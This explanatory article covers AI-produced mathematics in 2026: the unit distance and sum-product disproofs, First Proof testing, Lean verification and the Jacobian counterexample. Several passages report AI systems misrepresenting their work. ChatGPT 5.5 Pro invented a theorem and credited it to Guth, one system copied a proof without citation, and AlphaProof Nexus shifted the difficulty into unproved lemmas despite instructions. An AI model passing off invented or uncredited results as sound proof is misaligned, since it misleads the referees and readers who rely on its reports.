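OpenAI's proof shows that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible but doesn't compute it. The version by Alon and colleagues gives 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Because they use a single splitting prime, they have to make up for the missing primes with powers of 101 as high as about 7.6 × 10¹⁷. This makes the denominators, and therefore the number of points, enormous compared with the gain.

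Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014 by tightening nearly every step of the argument. Much of the improvement comes from using smaller primes. Primes that split completely throughout a tower tend to be very large, and a large T makes the gain in the formula 1 + log 2/log T small. Sawin lets primes split less than completely, so he can use 22 small ones, from 2 to 179.

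| Version | Exponent | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above 1, not computed | Fixed primes in fields of growing degree |
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | High powers of one prime |
| Sawin | 1.014 | Small primes that split only in part |
| Emmerich | 1.0152 | Computer search for better parameters |
| Emmerich, with Cordella | 1.031 | A tower that starts from 67 primes instead of 13 |

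Emmerich, who is not a number theorist, treated Sawin's choice of parameters as an optimization problem. A program that mutates and recombines candidate solutions found the exponent 1.0152 in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. By the end of June, contributors to the website MathOverflow had reported exponents above 1.036.

All these exponents describe what happens for extremely large n. The exponent of Erdős's grid is roughly 1 + 0.69/log log n, which stays above 1.014 until n has about 10²¹ digits. Sawin also showed that his way of combining the steps can't give an exponent above about 1.243, so it would need a new idea to reach 4/3.

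Tao reports that someone using Anthropic's Mythos model found a construction between Erdős's and OpenAI's that needs less number theory than OpenAI's. It uses fields built from many square roots and lets both the degree and the number of primes grow. This gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, which disproves Erdős's original, sharper conjecture but not the form with n^(1 + o(1)). A Lean package on Reservoir formalizes a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge that also uses less number theory to get a weaker bound than OpenAI's. Tao can imagine an alternative history in which someone found the intermediate construction first and then improved it with Golod–Shafarevich towers.

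### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company did not train it specifically for mathematics, build a system around it to search through proof strategies, or target it at this problem. It tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model, and Sellke and Sawhney verified the result.

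The proof paper, which OpenAI signed as a company, reproduces the prompt, which an AI wrote. The prompt asks for a complete proof or disproof and suggests no method. Price's prompt for problem 1196 hid the fact that the problem was open, but this one attributes the problem to Erdős and says that a bound slightly below n^(4/3) would not count. OpenAI adds that such a bound would be a major advance.

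An automated grading system then rated the model's answer as very likely correct, and only afterwards people at OpenAI examined it closely. They checked and rewrote the proof with AI assistance, then sent a draft to mathematicians elsewhere. People had also chosen the collection of problems, but according to OpenAI, nobody helped the model find the argument.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* says that OpenAI did not release the model's original output. However, the proof paper contains what OpenAI calls the verbatim final answer, which takes up about three pages and covers the whole argument. OpenAI published the model's reasoning only as *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which it describes as a rewritten summary.

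OpenAI also measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing time. The announcement does not give the size of the collection of Erdős problems or the results on the other problems in it. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that a success like this does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Older ideas and a failed attempt

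Alon and colleagues credit Golod and Shafarevich and two other groups with earlier ideas essential to the argument. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan, had sorted products of prime ideals into classes and compared two in the same class. They wanted a single number from this, for a question about class groups, whereas the new proof extracts a great many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to force primes to split while keeping a tower infinite. They could do this for infinitely many primes, so the proof did not need the model's careful balancing of the number of primes.

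Mathematicians had also built lattices from such towers for error-correcting codes and for packing spheres in many dimensions. Those problems concern high-dimensional space, so trying a high-dimensional lattice is much more natural there than for a problem in the plane. Alon and colleagues consider the move to fields of ever higher degree a novel part of the AI's argument.

Sawin explains why people would have had little reason to make that move. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of some other fixed field and let the number of primes grow. This gives Erdős's bound again whatever the field's degree, so someone who tried a few fields would see no sign that higher degrees help.

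Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, after a suggestion from Alexeev. He considered families of number fields of limited degree and made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to demand, and it is hard to keep any intuition while all of these change together. Tsimerman adds that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

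The model's answer names Golod and Shafarevich but not Ellenberg and Venkatesh, nor Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood notes that if a person had left out such references, colleagues would assume that person didn't know the earlier work. That assumption fails for a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it. Based on the chain of thought, Victor Wang thinks the model probably used the work of Hajir and his colleagues. He asks whether Hajir and his colleagues had expected an AI company to derive a headline result from it. He also points out that the idea of growing degree had already been decisive in other parts of number theory.

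### Patient search or an original idea?

The model may have succeeded because it knows a great deal and doesn't give up. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* takes this view in its title, and Bloom argues for it in detail. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory was sufficient. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's, and was slightly less surprised by the result once he knew that.

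Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if, a month earlier, it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Litt, who called the solution "quite clever and natural", suspects that specialists had settled on a wrong belief or didn't know the relevant field. He suggests that the pressure on mathematicians to specialize may have led them to miss some good results.

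Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

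Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin suggested to him, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. He thinks the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem, which brought several unexpected tools into geometry, would have needed a much longer series.

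Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. He bases this partly on the chain of thought, in which the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. He takes this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a tendency to attempt constructions. The model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. Alon, who believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, says that the construction uses its tools "in an elegant and clever way".

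The two views disagree more about what counts as an original idea than about what happened. Wide knowledge explains where the parts came from, and patience explains why the model kept going after a person might have stopped, but neither fully explains how it identified the approach that would work. Tsimerman had the right idea in mind and the necessary knowledge, but judged the approach unpromising. The rewritten chain of thought includes the suggestion that an enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance, followed by "Number fields deserve a closer look." That looks like a judgement about which idea to pursue. But readers have only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't tell how many equally hopeful remarks produced nothing useful.

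The proof uses towers, ideals and lattices, all of which existed already, and introduces no new concept. Bloom says that some geometers may be disappointed that it contains no new geometric tools. Yet Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and writes that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal.

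### The sum-product conjecture

Within two weeks, people had used fields of growing degree to disprove another conjecture of Erdős, the sum-product conjecture. Take a set A of numbers and form all sums and all products of two members, possibly the same one twice. The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5] has only 9 different sums, because its members are equally spaced, but it has 14 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} has only 9 different products, because each member is the same multiple of the one before, but it has 15 different sums, the most that five numbers can have. The conjecture was that no large set can have both few sums and few products: if A has N members, either the sums or the products number at least N^(2 − o(1)).

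*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most N^(2 − c), for some positive constant c. It improves on an older example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every number in an interval by every member of a short geometric progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Their example lowers the two counts only slightly, because the terms of a geometric progression spread apart so quickly.

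Number fields provide a denser substitute. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field, like 2 + √3, whose reciprocal is 2 − √3. In the right fields of large degree d, a great many units have moderately sized coordinates. Bloom and colleagues multiply each of these units by every integer in a box, that is, every integer whose coordinates lie within a certain range. Since the units are moderate in size, all sums of two of the resulting numbers fit into a box that isn't much larger. There are also fewer products than usual, because two of these units multiply to another unit of moderate size and many pairs give the same result.

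The number of products is at most N²/2^d. N is roughly a constant to the power d, so dividing by 2^d lowers the exponent of N by a fixed amount. As in the unit distance problem, this works only if d can grow without the discriminant growing too fast, and the fields again come from infinite towers. The reduction is tiny, and the team sketches a calculation that gives c of at least 0.00000087.

The conjecture may still be true for ordinary whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, October 2026) proves that sets of this type satisfy the conjecture if they all come from one fixed number field. This construction therefore needs number fields of growing degree, as OpenAI's did.

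People did most of this work. The team writes that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree, that they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and that the main ideas of the final proof are their own. The model suggested one lemma, a short argument that replaced a more complicated theorem about how close units can be to each other. Bloom had already thought about the problem quite a bit. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that once you know something might be possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) comments that the necessary ideas already existed but that the right combination was hard to find, and Bloom said the same about the unit distance proof. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes later tests in which the model disproved the conjecture on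 its own.

In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, a post of 31 May on his Erdős Problems website, Bloom (2026) sketches both constructions and tries to explain where they came from. Extending the method to other problems in geometry is harder. Sawin considered the related problem of how few different distances n points can determine. In that problem, a prime p contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, too little to offset the growth of the discriminant, whereas in the unit distance problem it contributes at least 2. He found a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

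## How AI proofs were checked, and the First Proof tests of 2026

Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the unit distance proof. Few AI proofs get that much expert attention, and many contain mistakes. Finding a mistake can take longer than producing the proof, because a wrong proof can look correct.

A research proof can contain hundreds of steps, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false step can leave the rest of the argument valid line by line, with nothing on the surface to reveal the error. A well-known trick proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that a and b are equal. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². This factors as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, so if both numbers are 1, then 2 = 1. The only mistake is cancelling a − b, which means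 dividing by 0.

Referees for First Proof, a series of tests of AI on unpublished research problems, found that the systems often wrote out routine steps meticulously but gave little detail on the difficult ones, which makes errors harder to find. In one solution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

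### Checking by models and by people

The quickest check is to have a model read the proof. Price pastes ChatGPT's answers into a fresh copy of the chatbot, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a built-in verifier that examines each proof so that the system can revise it. Such checks catch many slips, but most of the solutions that Aletheia's verifier passed in the trial on 700 Erdős problems were wrong. Of the 200 that experts marked as correct or incorrect, 137 were incorrect, and another 50 solved the problem as it was worded but not as Erdős had meant it.

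Bin Dong's group at Peking University built Rethlas, in which one part writes a proof and another criticizes it. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. OSVerify, which only checks proofs, has one agent propose errors and another decide whether they are real. It found an error in a number theory paper after three newer AI systems had found none in twelve rounds of review. Liu, who works on these systems, chose the examples, so they show that a better-organized check can help but not how often it does.

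Human referees can also judge whether an idea is new and whether the proof answers the intended question. But they are scarce, and some gaps are hard even for them to assess. In June 2026, thirty experts took part in grading 39 AI solutions for First Proof. One solution presented a crucial claim as a known fact. The referees established that the claim wasn't in the literature and spent a long time trying to prove it. They decided it was probably true, but still debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

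### What Lean checks

Lean removes the need to trust anyone's reading of the proof, but someone still has to read the statement. This is how one could enter the theorem that two odd numbers add up to an even number:

```lean
theorem odd_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by sorry
```

The first line introduces two integers, m and n, and the assumptions, labeled hm and hn, that both are odd. The second line gives the conclusion. The word "sorry" is a placeholder that Lean accepts where a proof is missing. Replacing "by sorry" with "hm.add_odd hn", which applies a theorem from the Mathlib library, completes the proof.

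Lean then guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It would reject a step that divides by zero without justification or cites a theorem that doesn't exist. But if someone had mistyped the last assumption as "Even m", the assumptions would contradict each other, because no integer is both odd and even. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that m + n is odd, or that 2 = 1.

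Lean would therefore have caught the 137 incorrect solutions from Aletheia, but not necessarily the 50 that did not address the question Erdős intended. If the formal statement has the same flaw as the informal wording, a proof of it can be valid without settling that question.

One way to get an AI proof into Lean is to write it in ordinary language and then translate it. According to Castelvecchi, Dong and his collaborators did this with their solution of an algebra problem. Barreto formalized the proof of problem 1196 with software from the Californian start-up Math, Inc., which also helped speed up the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work. Castelvecchi calls Viazovska's work the first high-profile result to be translated into Lean, but a team led by Johan Commelin had already formalized a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze.

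An AI system can also write its proofs in Lean from the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems by trial and error, did this when it helped reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### DeepMind's search through 353 formal statements

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind applied this approach to open problems in May 2026. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file like the one above, in which the theorem has "sorry" in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change.

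In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each one reasons about the problem, edits the file and runs Lean, whose error messages guide the next edit. When a session ends without a complete proof, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

In the full version, the model can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, which may prove it, disprove it or fail. The copies also share a database of unfinished proofs. Lean can't identify the most promising ones, because it only checks whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the results produce ratings like chess ratings. The system mostly builds on highly rated attempts but sometimes builds on others.

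The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public collection of Lean conjectures, and it solved nine. These come from seven numbered problems, because two of the problems have two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main question. The oldest, both parts of problem 12, date from 1970.

In Problem 125, for example, A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …), and B is the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N once N is large enough.

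The largest member of A below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 4⁴ = 256 is 85. Every sum is therefore at most 206 or at least 243, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are missing. This gap exists because 3⁵ and 4⁴ are close together. The AI's proof uses pairs of ever larger powers of 3 and 4 that are also close together, and combines the resulting gaps to show that the lower density is zero.

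Problem 125 was originally stated in terms of "density", without specifying which kind. The system first found a proof about natural density, which exists only when the share of numbers settles to a single value. The team then learned that the problem called for lower density, and the system proved that version too. The system also solved a problem from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample worked.

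For a second test, the team had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. The system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence, which catches many faulty translations. After a manual review, 44 proofs counted as new solutions to correctly translated conjectures.

Many of the failed attempts on Erdős problems had the same faults as bad proofs in ordinary language. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that turned out not to exist. A referee would have to notice these gaps in a written proof, but in Lean they were still marked by the word "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

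Running the system cost a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem it solved, excluding the money spent on the other 344 statements. Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate for their own later test includes failures and comes to roughly $10,000 for each problem that GPT-6 Astra solved.

The basic version later solved all nine problems as well, while AlphaProof on its own solved none. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on two harder problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others in the comparison. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic version's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. But they tried it only on problems the full version had already solved, so nobody knows how it would have done on all 353.

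### First Proof in February

The nine proofs show that a machine can find and check a solution without supervision. But a listed open problem may already have a solution in the literature, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't rule this out. First Proof avoids this by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without yet publishing the answers.

First Proof is named after the baking stage when dough first ferments in bulk. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including Williams, released ten questions from nine areas of mathematics and posted encrypted answers online. Each answer was a proof of about five pages or less. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that a longer paper builds on. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that models now search the literature so well that, when an answer is public, it is hard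 to tell whether a model solved the problem or found the answer.

Anyone could take part until the organizers released the answers on 13 February. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody checked whether people had helped or formally graded the solutions. According to Liu, expert reviewers judged that an internal OpenAI model had solved about five of the problems correctly, and most assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

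Publicly available models did worse. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that they confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. In their paper, the organizers say only that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. Castelvecchi writes that only one solution from the February round had been checked in Lean, and that three months later it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

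### The June test

For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. They accepted only publicly available models, or programs built on such models, which ruled out Aletheia. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. The contributors' own proofs were at most eight pages long.

Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that also included Price, used the same model but had other models review its answers. Tao co-led the team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose entry also used ChatGPT's model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

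At least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organizers counted an error as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second check. Referees couldn't fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

| | February | June | October |
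|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Judging | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks for wrong answers |
| Correct out of 10 | Aletheia 6, OpenAI's internal model about 5 | ProofCouncil 6, UCLA 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5, Momus 1 | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

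ProofCouncil failed to solve one problem because of a fault in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, so ProofCouncil probably would have too, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven". Technical faults also disrupted Momus. Together the four systems solved seven problems, but as *From Solvers to Research* points out, that doesn't mean any one system scored 70%.

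ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost $117 in total. ProofCouncil spent about $3,200 and the UCLA system about $4,800.

The scores are for deliberately difficult problems. Before the test, the organizers gave the candidate problems to several other models and removed one problem that followed directly from a published result. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten. Mathematicians' everyday questions may be easier for AI than these problems.

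### Comparing the strategies

People had already found short proofs for the First Proof problems, whereas a short proof may not exist for an open problem that a model fails to solve. The contributors also wrote down beforehand what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Referees could therefore compare the AI's strategy with one it couldn't have read, which isn't possible with an unsolved Erdős problem.

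Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a problem related to his theorem about the shortest possible paper Möbius band, a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. The theorem had been a conjecture for almost 50 years before he proved it. He changed the setting so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. One copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels, without citing it. These solutions count as the use of a known technique on the scale from rediscovery to the invention of a concept.

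ProofCouncil gave a more original solution to a problem about an equation for a quantity that changes under random noise. The problem was to determine whether the process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and people with different expertise to solve it. ProofCouncil used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from the contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and Abouzaid and colleagues call the approach novel. The novelty was in how it used existing tools, and the rest of the argument followed a classical route.

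On a third problem, the human and AI strategies each covered cases that the other did not. Several weights add up to 1, and each is included with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the included weights add up to at least p with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov linked the question to a famous conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/n, where n is any whole number, and for p = 2/n, where n is at least 6. The referees considered the argument for the 2/n case new.

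No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from the made-up theorem.

王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese summary of Nature's report on the test, quotes two explanations for such failures. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some problems the models' attempts lacked a key idea that people had used, while on others the approach was right but the models couldn't complete the details. Williams said the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, though not necessarily harder. Her explanation fits the Möbius band problem, where a closely related proof was available.

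Nature described the June test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The test covers only part of research, because the contributors had already chosen the questions and, in most cases, the concepts needed to state them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

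### October's higher scores

First Proof (2026) published a third round of ten new problems on 14 October. Wrong answers now lost marks, so a system could score higher by not answering than by sending referees a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right.

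ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem had at least one correct solution. The scores aren't directly comparable with June's because the problems were different, but the longer limit on the human proofs gives no reason to think the October problems were easier. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also included Humanize, a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. All of Humanize's solutions contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. Even the leading systems remained weak at writing and attribution. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

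### Length and Lean by December 2026

The three- or four-page limit that Castelvecchi reported in May still left room for important results, since the model's final answer on the unit distance problem took up only about three pages.

By October, ProofCouncil could solve nine out of ten problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Claude's 108-page manuscript in August exceeded the 100 pages that Luong had thought out of reach in May. Alexeev later formalized the manuscript's proof in Lean.

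One way to build longer proofs is to divide the work among agents. In Danus, another system that Liu describes, the agents share a growing network of facts that have already passed a check, so no single answer has to contain the whole argument. Danus took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had not solved.

Lean proofs also covered much more mathematics than they had in May. Luong said then that people could formalize only a handful of problems, and DeepMind's formal successes were mostly in areas where Mathlib was well developed. In August, OpenAI released Lean proofs for results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The formalization of the proof of problem 1196 in *LeanMarathon* has 3,988 lines, while the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis reportedly has about 17 million. By 29 October, four systems had perfect scores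 on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed less than six minutes and 56 cents per problem.

People still had to check that the formal statement of a result matched the informal one. In September, mathematicians disputed whether it did for an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow. Much AI mathematics also appeared without verification. About half of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October were unverified, and within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify examined eleven of the company's preprints and found mistakes in all of them.

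## July to September 2026: counterexamples and further open problems

Some AI results are easier to check than others. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and anyone comfortable with fractions can confirm the main point on paper. In early September, OpenAI's agents produced a proof of about 165 pages on the motion of fluids, and two mathematicians spent much of the autumn rewriting it so that others could follow it.

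### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three variables turns a triple of numbers (x, y, z) into another triple (p, q, r), where p, q and r are polynomials in x, y and z. Each output has a rate of change, or partial derivative, with respect to each input. The Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the 3 × 3 table of these derivatives, and it measures how much the map stretches a tiny volume around a point. If it isn't zero at a point, no two points close to that point land in the same place.

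For most maps the determinant varies from point to point. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, it sends no two points, however far apart, to the same place, and another polynomial map undoes it. In two variables, for example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The conjecture is easy to prove in one variable and still open in two.

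The counterexample is a map in three variables. With u = 1 + xy, it is

p = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term with x or y in it disappears. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

p = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

r = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

So this point also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). Changing the signs of x and y leaves p unchanged and flips the signs of q and r, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes there too. Since three points go to the same place, the map has no inverse.

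Multiplying out the general formula shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. For example, at (0, 0, −1/4), the derivatives of p with respect to x, y and z are 0, 0 and 1, those of q are −3/4, 1 and 0, and those of r are 2, 0 and 0, which gives −2. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the nine derivatives are quite different, but the determinant is again −2.

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post on X in which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the result. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

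### Why brute force was unlikely to find the map

In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's with a computer search for whole numbers, which found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A similar search for the Jacobian counterexample would have had little chance of success. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on What's new, Tao compares the number of conditions with the number of coefficients. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (the post mistakenly gives 1,299), all of which must be zero. A polynomial of degree 7 has only 120 coefficients, so p, q and r together have 360.

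A search that used some structure would have been easier. For instance, replacing x, y and z by tx, y/t and z/t² multiplies p, q and r by 1/t², 1/t and t. Searching only maps with this symmetry leaves far fewer coefficients to choose. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use a few simple properties to explain which terms appear in the map, but they don't explain the coefficients.

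Tao's post explains both geometrically. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors. Any one of them can be L, with the other two making up Q, so three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic.

Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. The condition a²e − abd + b²c = 1 removes this freedom. Its left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so the condition also rules out a shared root. If the cubic then changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it stays clear which one belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one for pairs that are close together but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires.

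The remaining difficulty is to get from pairs of polynomials to ordinary three-dimensional space. L and Q have five coefficients in total. The resultant condition reduces the number of dimensions to four, and requiring the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to be 1 reduces it to three. Tao shows that polynomial formulas match the set of pairs satisfying both conditions exactly with three-dimensional space, even though the set seems complicated and curved. He calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

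In these terms, the point (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The three points that map to it correspond to the choices L = t, L = s − t/2 and L = −s − t/2. The coordinate x is the coefficient of s in L, so the three points have x = 0, 1 and −1, respectively.

The tools all come from the classical algebra of polynomials, close to the conjecture's field. But mathematicians worked out this explanation after seeing the map, so it doesn't show how Claude Fable found it.

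### Ten results from OpenAI in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They came from an internal version of Astra, which, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the company released in September as GPT-6 Astra. The results are:

- Equal balls in a space of very many dimensions can't fill it as densely as earlier bounds allowed.
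- There are exponentially better bounds on how many strings of 0s and 1s a code can contain if any two must differ in a given number of places.
- Some groups are not sofic, a property explained below.
- Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them, is false.
- A formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, needs at least about n⁴/log n operations for an n × n table.
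- If two players with quantum resources can't be sure of winning a game, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially.
- Finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard even if the answer need only be roughly right.
- In every dimension, mathematicians now know the largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it.
- The number of points that k colours can link without a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in k (Erdős problem 183).
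- Results on how many links a network can have while avoiding certain smaller networks settle Erdős problems 146 and 180.

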